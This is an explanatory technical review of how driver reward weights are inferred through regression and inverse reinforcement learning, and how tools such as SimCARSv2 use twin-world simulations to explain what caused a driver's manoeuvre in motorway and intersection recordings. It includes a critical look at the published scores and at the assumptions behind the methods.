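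Another way to represent a preference for a middle value is to measure how far each outcome is from a preferred value. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) does this for pairs of powered chairs whose passengers want to talk as they travel. The drivers in the study kept about 1.4 metres apart, so the planner penalises departures from a preferred separation. It also penalises departures from a preferred speed, which depends on how sharply the path curves. All the weights are zero or positive, and a larger weight means that the driver cares more about staying near the preferred value.

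This is easier to read, but someone has to supply the preferred values. Morales and Ferreri fitted one set of weights to 900 instants sampled from 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. But an investigator with only a single manoeuvre by an unknown driver has to assume that the driver's normal preferred speed is the speed they ended up at.

### Metrics that the manoeuvre cannot separate

Sometimes several sets of weights fit the targets equally well. If none of the simulated actions leads to a crash, the collision metric is 1 for all of them. It is then identical to the constant term, so the regression can determine only the sum of their weights. The headway metric has the same problem if every action leaves a gap of more than two seconds.

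Suppose the collision weight and the constant add up to 0.6. A driver whose collision weight is the full 0.6 would give up that much reward to avoid a crash, while a driver whose constant is the full 0.6 doesn't mind crashing. Both fit the observed scene perfectly. But if one of the actions would cause a crash in the counterfactual scene, the first driver might avoid it and the second might choose it.

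The software then has to pick one of these solutions. Howard and colleagues use QR decomposition with column pivoting, from the linear algebra library Eigen. According to Eigen's *Solving linear least squares systems*, this method does not generally find the solution with the smallest weights when columns are redundant, although others in the library do. The smallest solution here would put 0.3 on each. That would at least make the planner avoid crashes, but the even split would come from a mathematical convention, so it would not be evidence about the driver.

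### Did the driver want what happened?

All these calculations assume that the driver wanted the outcome that occurred. The real outcome has a distance of zero from itself, so its target is 1, the highest possible value, whether or not the driver wanted it.

It is often reasonable to assume that a manoeuvre's outcome is roughly what the driver intended. For example, a driver who brakes gently and settles at a comfortable distance from the car ahead probably meant to do so. The assumption is less reasonable when other people affect the result. Suppose a driver speeds up to pass a lorry, but the lorry speeds up too, and the driver ends up beside it. The simulated outcomes that leave the car beside the lorry get the highest targets, so the regression searches for weights that make this position attractive, even though the driver wanted to be in front.

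Fitting the weights to a single instant is meant to capture momentary lapses, but it makes them harder to recognise as mistakes. If a driver glances at a phone and gets too close, the regression can represent the mistake only as a change in what the driver wanted. One lapse would have little influence on weights fitted to many manoeuvres by the same driver, but it is the only evidence when the fit uses a single instant.

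Morales and Ferreri make a similar assumption, since they treat the simulated path closest to the driver's actual movement as the one the driver chose. Pooling the 900 instants reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and requiring non-negative weights rules out some odd conclusions, such as that a driver wants to be as far as possible from the preferred speed. SimCARSv2 allows negative weights, and couldn't represent a preference for a middle speed without them.

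The assumption is least plausible in a crash, when an investigator may most need an explanation. The external force in a collision can be thousands of newtons, so every safe alternative would be very far from the real outcome and get a target close to zero. Only a simulated crash with almost the same force could get a high target. If the alternatives included such a crash, the regression would tend to give avoiding collisions a negative weight, as if the driver had wanted to crash. Otherwise, all the targets would be close to zero, and so would the weights.

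Howard knew of no collisions in highD, a set of German motorway recordings that supplied most of the test scenes. For the thesis, Howard created one crash by altering a recorded scene so that a car changed lane into another car, but analysed it without fitting the drivers' weights.

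## How do inferred weights produce a causal explanation, and how accurate is it?

Once SimCARSv2 has fitted a driver's weights, it uses them to plan the driver's manoeuvre twice, once in the world as recorded and once in a copy of that world where another car's earlier action never happened. If the plans differ enough, the program labels the earlier action a cause of the manoeuvre. Howard and colleagues call this twin-world counterfactual inference.

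### The twin-world comparison

As before, C's action is the possible cause of A's. The program works through pairs of actions in which C acted first. For each pair, it does the following:

1. It fits A's reward weights to A's action.
2. It returns to the moment when A acted, simulates A's options in the recorded world and picks the one with the highest reward.
3. It builds a copy of the world in which C carries on with its previous action. If C braked from 30 to 20 metres per second, for example, the simulated C keeps aiming for 30.
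4. It plans for A again in this copy, with the same weights.
5. It measures the difference between the two plans and declares C's action a cause if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The output is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus the weights for each affected action. In an explanation such as "A slowed down because C pulled out, as A wanted to keep a safe distance", the cause comes from an arrow and A's motive comes from the weights.

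The program compares the two plans' target speeds and lanes, and the times for reaching them. The difference is:

D = 0.1 × √[s² + (t − t′)² + 10k + (u − u′)²]

Here s is the difference in target speed divided by the average of the two speeds, t is the time for reaching the speed, and u is the time for reaching the lane. A prime marks the plan for the altered world, and k is 1 if the target lanes differ and 0 if they are the same. Changing one part of a plan at a time gives these values:

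| Change in the plan | D |
|---|---|
| Target speed of 25 instead of 30 | 0.018 |
| Target speed of 0 instead of 30 | 0.200 |
| Same speed, reached 2.5 seconds later | 0.250 |
| Different lane | 0.316 |

By this measure, coming to a complete stop is a smaller change than reaching the same speed 2.5 seconds later. Howard tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and got the best results at 0, where any difference between the plans counts. At 0.1, a change in target speed alone would count only if one speed were more than three times the other, so the program would ignore most ordinary braking.

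### A stand-in for the real action

Both plans are simulated. The but-for test depends on whether A's real action would have happened without C's, but the program checks whether its own planner would have chosen differently. Howard acknowledges this substitution and the risk that the planner does not reflect how the driver really thinks. The fitted weights are meant to reduce that risk.

When the program compares two simulated plans, many flaws in the simulation affect both equally and cancel out. If it instead compared A's recorded action with a simulated one, any flaw in the simulation could look like an effect of C's action.

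But the planner may fail to reproduce the manoeuvre, as in the earlier three-action example where the fitted weights left every action tied. Suppose A's driver braked, but the planner holds speed in both worlds. Because the plans match, the program reports that C had no effect, even though it never reproduced the braking it was meant to explain. The program could guard against this by comparing the first plan with the recorded action and giving no answer when they differ. Howard describes no such check and does not report how often the two match.

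### SimCARSv1 and its collision test

The first version of the system, SimCARSv1, did no planning for the affected driver. Instead, Howard and Kunze simulated four versions of each scene: with both actions, without A's action, without C's action, and with neither. They then checked whether A's action was a good idea only because C had acted.

They tried three ways of judging this. The first used a fixed reward, the same for every driver:

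R = (1 − e^(−T)) × N × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.1v))

T is the time to collision in seconds, N is 1 if there has been no collision and 0 otherwise, and v is the speed in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the reward is 0.96 with four seconds to collision and 0.62 with one second. The program takes the lowest reward that A would experience in each version of the scene and calculates:

(both actions − C's action only) + (neither action − A's action only)

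The first bracket is what A gained by acting, given that C had acted. The second is what A would have lost by acting if C had not acted. If the total reaches a threshold, the program reports a causal link.

Howard illustrates this with a red car that brakes to avoid a vehicle ahead, followed by a green car that also brakes. If green had not braked, it would have hit red, so the first bracket is large. If red had not braked, it would have hit the vehicle ahead, and green would have been unharmed whether or not it braked. Braking would still have made green slightly safer, so the second bracket is negative. The total is about 0.69, which is enough for a causal link at any threshold up to that value.

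The second method ignores the reward and considers only collisions between A and C. Howard and Kunze call it the agency test, because a collision takes away a driver's ability to carry out a plan. Provided that the real scene had no such collision, there are four cases:

| Case | What the simulations show | Causal link? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | If C acts, A must act to avoid a crash; if neither acts, there is no crash | Yes |
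| Passive | If C does not act, A's action leads to a crash; if neither acts, there is no crash | Yes |
| Mutual effect motive | A must act to avoid a crash whether or not C acts | No |
| Facilitation | If C does not act, there is a crash whatever A does | No, because the test cannot tell |

The green car's braking is an active case. A passive case would be a driver who speeds up after the car in front does, when speeding up would have caused a crash if the car in front had not. The test needs no fitted weights because it assumes only that drivers want to avoid hitting each other.

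The third method, a hybrid, starts with the agency test and adds links when the fixed reward is above its threshold, except in the last two cases in the table.

Howard and Kunze tested all three methods on 3,396 motorway scenes, each containing two cars in convoy and one unrelated car. They scored the results by precision (the share of reported links that are true), recall (the share of true links that were reported) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two). The best F1 was 0.514 for the fixed reward, 0.649 for the agency test and 0.643 for the hybrid. The hybrid did best at the strictest threshold, where the reward had the least influence, so the reward seems to have added more errors than correct links. Howard and Kunze suggested learning a reward instead of assuming one.

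SimCARSv1 also had a logical flaw. It set A's action in all four simulations, so A could not respond to C. Howard accepts that the links it found were therefore not strictly causal. SimCARSv2 addresses this by putting the driver's planning inside the causal model. It uses models from Howard and Kunze (2024), *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, which can also handle vehicles entering and leaving a scene.

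### Looking for causes in speed data alone

The main alternatives in these experiments simulate nothing. Temporal causal discovery searches recorded measurements, such as the speeds of several cars over time, for patterns that suggest that one influences another. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, compared ten such methods. Three did best:

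- DYNOTEARS predicts each car's speed or acceleration from the recent values for all the cars. It penalises large coefficients and reports a link wherever one remains above a cut-off.
- MVGC, or multivariate Granger causality, checks whether predictions for one car get worse when it leaves out another car's past.
- TiMINo uses the fact that random fluctuations in a cause carry over into its effect. Howard, in *Causal Discovery*, an article for general readers, gives the example that random changes in temperature affect ice-cream sales, but random changes in sales don't affect the temperature.

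The test scenes contained a two-car convoy and an unrelated third car. Howard explains that the third car was included because, with only two cars, a program could assume a link between them, guess its direction at random and be right half the time.

On artificial data, MVGC and TiMINo had F1 scores close to the maximum of 1. On real driving, the best score was about 0.565, from DYNOTEARS. Howard and Kunze point out that each artificial scene had 12 interactions between the convoy cars, always with a reaction time of half a second. The real scenes typically lasted 30 seconds or less and had a few interactions at most, and human reaction times vary. Real scenes therefore provide little data for methods that learn from repetition. Simulating a single pair of actions doesn't require repetition, but the result depends on how well the simulation represents the driver.

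### The 115 motorway scenes

For the later experiments, Howard selected new scenes from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 16.5 hours of recordings from six locations, with 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes.

Howard's program searched these recordings automatically for scenes that met several conditions:

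- One car directly followed another in the same lane, less than 10 metres behind.
- The car in front had more than 20 metres of clear road ahead.
- Each of the two cars varied its speed by more than 20% of its maximum.
- At least one other car was present, with every such car in a separate lane.
- No car changed lane, and the recording covered all of them for at least 10 seconds.

This produced 115 scenes. In each, Howard counted the two cars in convoy as the only linked pair. The scoring ignored the direction of the link because the front car can make the rear car brake, and a tailgating rear car can make the front car speed up.

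These true links come from a rule about distance and speed, since nobody asked the drivers why they slowed down. The rule is reasonable for cars so close together, but it can wrongly link two drivers who are both slowing for a queue ahead. It can also miss a real link. If a car in the next lane speeds up and closes a gap that A's driver wanted to move into, A may slow down because of it, but the scoring counts that link as a false alarm.

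A program also gets full credit for a link between two cars if it finds a causal relation between any of their actions, even if it gets the action or the motive wrong. No car in these scenes changes lane, so the scores provide no direct evidence about explanations of lane changes.

### How the methods scored

Howard reports these averages across the 115 scenes, using the settings that gave each method its best F1:

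| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCARSv2 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.749 |
| SimCARSv1, fixed reward | 0.333 | 0.904 | 0.420 |
| SimCARSv1, agency test | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| SimCARSv1, hybrid | 0.790 | 0.896 | 0.773 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.118 | 0.800 | 0.197 |
| TiMINo | 0.070 | 0.687 | 0.125 |
| MVGC | 0.025 | 0.330 | 0.046 |
| Random guessing | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0.110 |

Each scene has only one true link, so recall is the share of scenes in which a method found it. SimCARSv2 found it in 96 of the 115 scenes, the fixed reward in 104 and the agency test in 103. DYNOTEARS found it in 92, the same number as random guessing. Random guessing had low precision because the scenes contained many unrelated pairs. The 2023 scenes had only three cars each, which is one reason not to compare their F1 scores with these.

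SimCARSv2's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which would be impossible if F1 were the harmonic mean of those two averages. Howard instead calculates F1 for each scene and then takes the mean. A scene in which SimCARSv2 reports no links gets an F1 of 0, but Howard leaves it out of the average precision. For the older methods, such scenes count as zero precision. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to DYNOTEARS, but correcting it could raise DYNOTEARS's precision only to about 0.15.

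The published figures are not entirely consistent. Howard and colleagues' conference paper gives SimCARSv2 an F1 of 0.768, which differs from the thesis, although the recall is the same. For SimCARSv1, the text of Howard's thesis gives best F1 scores of 0.349 for the fixed reward, 0.851 for the agency test and 0.725 for the hybrid, all different from those in its table. Howard writes that only the agency test beat SimCARSv2, which is true if the hybrid scored 0.725, as in the text, but not if it scored 0.773, as in the table. With either set of figures, the agency test scores highest and the fixed reward scores well below SimCARSv2.

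### Did the fitted weights help?

SimCARSv2 had about two and a half times the precision of the fixed-reward system but missed eight more true links. Howard and colleagues conclude that the regression captures drivers' priorities effectively. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two systems differ in several other ways.

SimCARSv2 has a more detailed physical model than SimCARSv1, with motor torque and air resistance. It counts a change of speed as an action only if the change lasts at least 2.5 seconds, compared with one second in SimCARSv1. Its reward uses different metrics and adds them instead of multiplying them. Most importantly, it lets A's driver replan, while SimCARSv1 compared rewards for actions fixed in advance. Any of these changes could have removed false links.

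An ablation, which changes only one component, could separate these effects. For example, Howard could have run SimCARSv2 with the same weights for every driver, or given each driver the weights fitted to another driver. If precision had stayed near 0.83, the fitted weights would have contributed little to it. Neither the thesis nor the conference paper reports such a test.

The agency test gives further reason for doubt, since it beat SimCARSv2 by 0.088 in F1 without fitting any weights. The 115 scenes are too few to measure that gap precisely, because scores varied widely between scenes, with standard deviations of 0.37 for SimCARSv2 and 0.32 for the agency test. Even so, these results give no evidence that fitting weights identifies links between cars better than simply assuming that drivers avoid crashes.

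The choice of scenes probably helped the agency test. The unrelated cars stay in their own lanes, so adding or removing a change of speed should seldom make them collide with anyone, and the test should rarely find a false link. SimCARSv2's planner, however, considers changing lanes, which gives cars in other lanes more chances to affect its plans.

Scenes like these also make individual weights less important. At 15 metres per second, a car covers a 10-metre gap in two thirds of a second. If the car ahead brakes hard, almost any driver who cares about safety will brake too, whatever weight they put on speed. As noted earlier, an explainer can identify the cause of a lane change without weights when one action is better on every metric. Many of the convoy scenes may be similar. A fairer test of fitted weights would use scenes in which reasonable drivers would respond differently from one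 another.

Howard shows two highD scenes that may be closer to this. In one, the front car of the convoy gradually speeds up on a busy motorway and the rear car does the same. In the other, both slow down and later speed up. SimCARSv2 found only the true link in each, while the agency test found no links. Howard suggests that SimCARSv2 is more sensitive to subtle changes, which makes sense because a test that detects only crashes can't find a link when neither action would lead to one. But Howard chose these scenes because SimCARSv2 did better in them, so they can't show how often it does better.

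At higher thresholds, SimCARSv2 reports false links at a lower rate than the agency test but misses more true ones. An investigator might accept this to avoid wrongly blaming a driver. Howard thinks further tuning could let SimCARSv2 match the agency test, since its metrics already include collisions, but admits that its large number of settings is a weakness.

### Four scenes in detail

The scores concern only links between cars, so the evidence about motives comes from four scenes that Howard and colleagues examined individually. One scene is from highD, and two are from inD, a set of drone recordings of four German intersections. *The inD Dataset* (2019) reports that it covers more than 11,500 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, over 10 hours. The fourth scene is from exiD, which covers motorway entries and exits. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025)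 reports that exiD contains about 16 hours of recordings of 69,172 vehicles at seven German interchanges.

In the first scene, C turns right at an intersection, and A continues straight and accelerates. The program finds that A would have slowed down if C had also gone straight. A's weights indicate that A has a preferred speed and wants more headway. The explanation is that C's turn cleared the road, so A could speed up.

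In the second scene, A joins a motorway from a slip road, just after C accelerates in the lane A is entering. If C had not accelerated, A would have had to slow down before merging or risk a collision. The weights indicate that A wanted to change lane and avoid a crash.

Both explanations are plausible. Howard adds that the weights justify what A does in both worlds, but this is weak evidence that the weights are right, because the program used those weights to choose both plans. Independent evidence could come from sources such as the driver's own account or the same driver's behaviour in a similar scene.

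The third scene is less convincing. C changes lane, and A then overtakes another vehicle. A moves right to overtake in the thesis but left in the conference paper. According to both, without C's lane change A would first have moved the opposite way and then crossed into the lane that C entered in the recording. The program's explanation is therefore that C's lane change caused A's choice of side, because A wanted to avoid a collision.

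Howard finds this counterfactual plan odd and suggests two reasons for it. The reward doesn't account for laws about which side to overtake on, and the lane metric may have distorted the plan, since A ends up on the same side in either case. A third possible reason is that the planner chooses only one action at a time. Overtaking usually takes several, and Howard acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that the planner would need to look further ahead to handle them.

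The fourth scene, at another intersection, is a clear failure. The program reports a link between two cars, and Howard thinks they probably did influence each other. But in both simulated worlds, a car veers off the road. The map divides lanes into segments, and the program has no rule for what a car should do where a segment ends or branches. No metric rewards staying on the road either, so the planner will steer a car off it whenever that produces a higher total.

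Under the scoring used for the 115 motorway scenes, this result would count as a success because the program linked the right pair of cars. But the explanation is worthless, since it compares two actions that no driver would have taken. A high F1 therefore does not guarantee that the reasoning behind the links is sound.

### Missing motives

Howard and colleagues suspect that SimCARSv2 missed some true links because none of the metrics measures what the driver cares about, which leads the regression to give weight to the wrong ones. This is the proxy problem described earlier, and the four scenes show how it could happen.

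In the merging scene, A probably moved across the road because it had to leave the slip road before it ended. No metric represents the end of a lane or the driver's destination, so the method uses the lane metric as a proxy and infers that A wanted to move across the road. This does little harm to the explanation here, because A would have needed to merge whether or not C accelerated.

In the overtaking scene, the same kind of proxy may have caused larger errors. The lane metric can represent a wish to move left or right, but a driver who overtakes usually wants to get past a slower vehicle and may later move back. Weights that fit the first movement can therefore predict the rest of the manoeuvre poorly.

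Howard suggests that a real vehicle could supply its destination, which would show which way it should go at a junction. An investigator with only a drone recording would have to infer the destination from the car's route.

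## How are reward weights inferred from many trajectories?

SimCARSv2 fits a driver's weights to one manoeuvre. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods instead fit one set of weights to many trajectories. Scenes that offer different choices can then reveal more about the trade-offs a driver will make.

### Matching averages

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic problem of finding which rewards would make an agent's observed policy the best one available. The answer always includes some useless rewards, such as one that scores every outcome zero and so makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed policy beat its alternatives by a wide margin.

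In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng changed the goal from finding the reward to reproducing the behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of metrics such as speed and headway, two drivers with the same average for every metric have the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A program that matches a driver's averages therefore does as well as the driver under the driver's own weights, even if it never recovers those weights. That is enough for training a machine to drive, but explaining the driver's behaviour requires the weights.

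Many different patterns of behaviour have the same averages. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the possible trajectories as evenly as the averages allow. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this as making no assumptions beyond the averages. The main alternative, maximum-margin IRL, looks for reward weights that make the observed behaviour score better than other behaviour by a wide margin. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), it works very well when one reward is clearly better than the others. Maximum-entropy IRL has become more common for driving, partly because it allows for drivers who do different things in similar situations.

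### The maximum-entropy formula

The highest-entropy pattern always has the same mathematical form:

P(trajectory) = e^R / Z, where R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a metric added up over the trajectory, each w is its weight, and R is the trajectory's reward. Z is the sum of e^R over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one trajectory's reward is higher than another's by 1, the driver is about 2.7 times as likely to take it. The model therefore describes a driver who usually picks a good trajectory but sometimes picks a worse one.

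To fit the weights, a program searches for the values that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For one trajectory, the logarithm of the probability is R − log Z. A small increase in the weight on headway raises R in proportion to the headway the driver actually kept. It also raises log Z, in proportion to the average headway that the model expects. The slope, or gradient, for each weight is therefore:

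observed metric − expected metric

The program raises the weight on headway if the driver kept more headway than the model predicts, and lowers it if the driver kept less. It recalculates the expected metrics after every change and stops when they equal the observed ones, so the method still matches averages. When the reward is a weighted sum, the search also can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

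### One step by hand

The three actions from the earlier regression example can show how this works. Suppose this time that the driver accelerated.

| Action | Headway | Speed | Probability at the start | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Hold speed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accelerate | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

With both weights at zero, the three actions are equally likely, so the expected headway is 0.6 and the expected speed is 0.7. The driver's action scored 0.2 for headway and 1.0 for speed, so the gradient is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for headway and 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 for speed.

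Adding the whole gradient to the weights makes them −0.4 and 0.3. The rewards become −0.28 for braking, −0.03 for holding speed and 0.22 for accelerating. Raising e to the power of each reward gives 0.76, 0.97 and 1.25, and dividing each by their total gives the probabilities in the last column.

The maximum-entropy method only needs to know which action the driver took, whereas Howard's regression had to assume how much the driver would have liked each rejected action. The two methods share one weakness, though. If the driver had held speed, the observed metrics would have equalled the expected ones from the start, so the gradient and the weights would have been zero, as if the driver had no preferences.

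### Why the weights can grow without limit

After the first step, the model's expected headway is 0.53 and its expected speed is 0.75. The driver still kept less headway and went faster than this, so the next gradient is −0.33 and 0.25, which points in the same direction as the first. The expected metrics equal the observed ones only if the probability of accelerating is exactly 1, which no finite weights can produce. Weights of −4 and 3 give a probability of 92%, and weights of −8 and 6 give 99.3%. Scaling the weights up further always improves the fit slightly, so the search never converges.

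More trajectories don't solve this if some set of weights ranks the driver's choice first every time, but inconsistent choices do. If the driver met this scene three times, accelerating twice and braking once, the weights would settle at about −0.84 and 0.63, giving accelerating a probability of 51% and braking 18%. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the driver chose, as well as what the driver wanted. Morales and Ferreri interpret it this way in their study of powered chairs, where larger weights describe a more deterministic driver.

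The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, from the quantity the program maximises. With λ at 0.01, the weights inferred from the single acceleration are about −3.1 and 2.3, and the probability of accelerating is 86%. With λ at 0.001, the value that Morales and Ferreri use, the weights are about −5.7 and 4.3, and the probability is 97%. The analyst's choice of λ can therefore make the same driving decision look hesitant or almost certain.

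### Choosing candidate trajectories

The example had only three actions, but a real driver can steer and accelerate by any amount at any moment. Calculating Z exactly would mean adding up e^R over infinitely many trajectories. The original method avoided this by working on problems with a limited number of states, but a car's position on a road varies continuously.

*Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) inferred individual styles from highway driving by replacing the expected metrics with those of the single best trajectory under the current weights. In the example above, the search would stop after one step because accelerating is already the best action with weights of −0.4 and 0.3, so the observed metrics match those of the best action. The weights no longer grow without limit, but the search stops at the first weights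 that reproduce the choice.

Another approach approximates the reward near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic curve, which gives Z a simple formula. This assumes that the driver's trajectory was better than any small variation on it.

A third approach generates a limited set of candidate trajectories and treats them as the driver's only options. The choice of candidates affects the inferred weights, because the expected metrics are averages over these candidates. If braking were missing from the example, the first gradient would be half as large.

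### Individual drivers on a Californian highway

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) used candidate trajectories to study drivers in NGSIM, a public set of American traffic recordings. The data came from 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101.

For each five-second scene, their program generated up to 33 candidate trajectories. Each had one of 11 target speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, and either stayed in lane or moved one lane to the left or right. A smooth curve joined the car's current state to each target. The program then simulated each candidate among the surrounding cars, which followed their recorded paths. If the candidate left them too little room, a standard car-following formula slowed them down.

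The reward included:

- speed
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes)
- risk in front and behind, each calculated as e^(−gap in seconds)
- the total braking that the car forced on others
- collisions

The program learned all the weights except the one on collisions, which Huang and colleagues fixed at −10 because this made the model more accurate. Fixing this weight also avoids a problem in SimCARSv2, where the collision weight is arbitrary if no simulated action leads to a crash.

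The researchers selected 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. For each vehicle, they fitted individual weights to 35 scenes and tested them on another 15. They also fitted one general set of weights to 150 scenes from 20 vehicles. They measured error as the distance between the real and predicted positions after five seconds.

| Model | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Individual weights | 2.07 m |
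| General weights | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lane | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The gap between the learned weights and the simpler models is partly due to the scoring. Huang and colleagues scored the learned weights on the closest of the three most probable candidates, but scored the simpler models on a single prediction.

The researchers cut each vehicle's drive through the area, which took about 50 to 70 seconds, into 50 five-second scenes, so the scenes must overlap. They picked the test scenes at random, so most of them probably share several seconds of driving with a scene used for fitting, which gives the individual weights a further advantage. The low test error is therefore weak evidence that these weights would predict the same driver's behaviour on another road, or in a scene with one event removed.

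A different result matters more for counterfactuals. When the program kept the surrounding cars on their recorded paths, as if other drivers never react to the candidate trajectory, the training error for individual weights fell from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but the test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres. Huang and colleagues suggest that some candidates then looked dangerous only because no other driver made room for them.

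The main test also used the surrounding cars' recorded movements, which an explainer doesn't have for a hypothetical case, such as one where the car in front never braked. When the program had to forecast those movements, the error rose to 2.32 metres for individual weights and 2.72 metres for general ones.

Huang and colleagues also use the weights to explain particular manoeuvres. In one scene, a driver overtakes on the right, and the model assigns that choice a probability of nearly 75%. They explain the choice by saying that staying in lane would have brought the driver too close to the car ahead, while moving left would have slowed the car behind, which this driver preferred to avoid. Howard's system aims to produce the same kind of explanation. But the only support for Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the weights predict the manoeuvre, and the driver might have moved right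 for a reason outside the list of metrics.

### Adding courtesy

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) extends the list by testing whether drivers care about inconveniencing others. It measures inconvenience as the increase in another driver's cost (a reward with its sign reversed) over the lowest cost that driver could have had in an alternative world. In the three alternatives considered, the first driver's car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. The last resembles the altered world in SimCARSv2, but Howard uses the comparison to find causes, while here it is part of the driver's reward.

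Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 from NGSIM and fitted the weights to 100 of them, using the quadratic approximation. On the other 53, adding the courtesy metric brought the planned paths significantly closer to the real ones. It also changed the other weights:

| Metric | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1.0 | 1.0 |
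| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

The metrics have different units, so it makes little sense to compare the numbers within a column, but comparing them across a row is more informative. Although both sets of weights came from the same 100 lane changes, the weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100 relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, and the weight on jerk rose by a similar factor. An explainer would put much more emphasis on the driver's wish to keep up speed if it used the first set, and would emphasise smoothness and consideration for others if it used the second.

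The second set of weights is preferable because it predicts better, although adding another metric might change the weights again. Fitting to 100 manoeuvres instead of one did not remove the problem of missing metrics, which Howard and colleagues suspected in their own system.

### Learned and hand-tuned costs

Researchers could also choose sensible weights by hand instead of fitting them. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared both options on city driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They fitted weights to 10,564 short recordings and tested them on 2,246 others. For each recording, the program generated 10 to 30 candidate trajectories, and a neural network predicted how other road users would respond to each.

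The learned weights matched the recorded driving much better than weights an expert had tuned by hand. Maximum-margin IRL did almost as well as maximum-entropy IRL, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from using data rather than from the particular inference method.

The study describes the demonstrations as human driving, but the researchers inferred the weights only from the vehicle labelled as the self-driving car in each scene. They chose these vehicles because none drove aggressively or unsafely. The weights therefore describe how Waymo's cars moved, which may differ from how an ordinary motorist drives.

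A neural classifier received the same candidates and predictions but scored each candidate directly, without a list of weighted metrics. The candidate closest to the recorded trajectory was among the classifier's top three in 68.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for the learned weights. The classifier was slightly better at predicting whether the car would speed up or slow down, and slightly worse at predicting lane changes. The reward with readable weights was about as accurate as the classifier, which is a good reason to prefer it. But since a model without such weights predicted nearly as well, accurate prediction is poor evidence that drivers weigh up those metrics.

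### Recent methods

The basic approach was still in use in 2026, when Morales and Ferreri fitted their weights with the same maximum-entropy formula, a limited set of candidates and a penalty on large weights.

Other researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. In adversarial IRL, a classifier is trained to distinguish human actions from those of an artificial driver, while the artificial driver is trained to produce actions that the classifier cannot distinguish from human ones. The reward comes from what the classifier has learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) develops a version in which people plan different distances ahead in different situations, whereas the standard version assumes that they add up rewards over the whole future.

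The model was tested on 47 people who had played a driving game in which they overtook cars on a three-lane road. Letting the planning distance vary raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 62.9% to 71.8% in traffic scenarios the model had not seen. However, behavioural cloning, which copies people's actions without inferring any reward, and a simple rule based on time to collision both reached 79.4%.

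The reward did help on a different measure, how often each participant overtook every car. The rates for artificial drivers trained by Kim and colleagues' method differed from the participants' rates by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for cloning. A model that is better at predicting the next action can therefore be worse at reproducing a whole drive. Reproducing the whole drive may matter more to an explainer who wants to know how a driver would have continued after one event was removed.

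Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards from their method with those from standard adversarial IRL and found an average correlation of 0.86 in the driving game. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on how far ahead the model assumes people plan. But both methods used data from the same people and share most of their other assumptions, so they could share errors too.

### Good predictions from different weights

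Different weights can give identical predictions, as the three-action example shows. After one step, the weights were −0.4 on headway and 0.3 on speed, which describe a driver who dislikes headway. Weights of 2.6 and 4.3 describe a driver who likes both headway and speed, but they give the same probabilities for braking, holding speed and accelerating because the differences between the three rewards are the same. The method reached the negative headway weight only because it started with both weights at zero. A penalty on large weights would favour the same answer because its weights are smaller.

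Suppose a lane opens up, so the driver can either accelerate as before, which scores 0.2 for headway and 1.0 for speed, or move over, which scores 0.9 for headway and 0.8 for speed. The first set of weights gives accelerating a probability of 58%, while the second gives moving over a probability of 72%. This difference could determine what caused a manoeuvre, but no number of test scenes like the original one would reveal it.

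Having many trajectories helps most when they come from different scenes. If the driver always picks the best action, and accelerates in the original scene but moves over in the new one, the weight on headway must be positive and the weight on speed must be between 1.33 and 3.5 times as large. A thousand copies of either scene would narrow down the weights less than these two scenes do together. This assumes the driver had the same weights in both scenes.

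Few researchers have checked such models beyond their prediction scores. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) chose an IRL driver model for its case study partly because nobody had validated that type before.

### Simulated drivers with known weights

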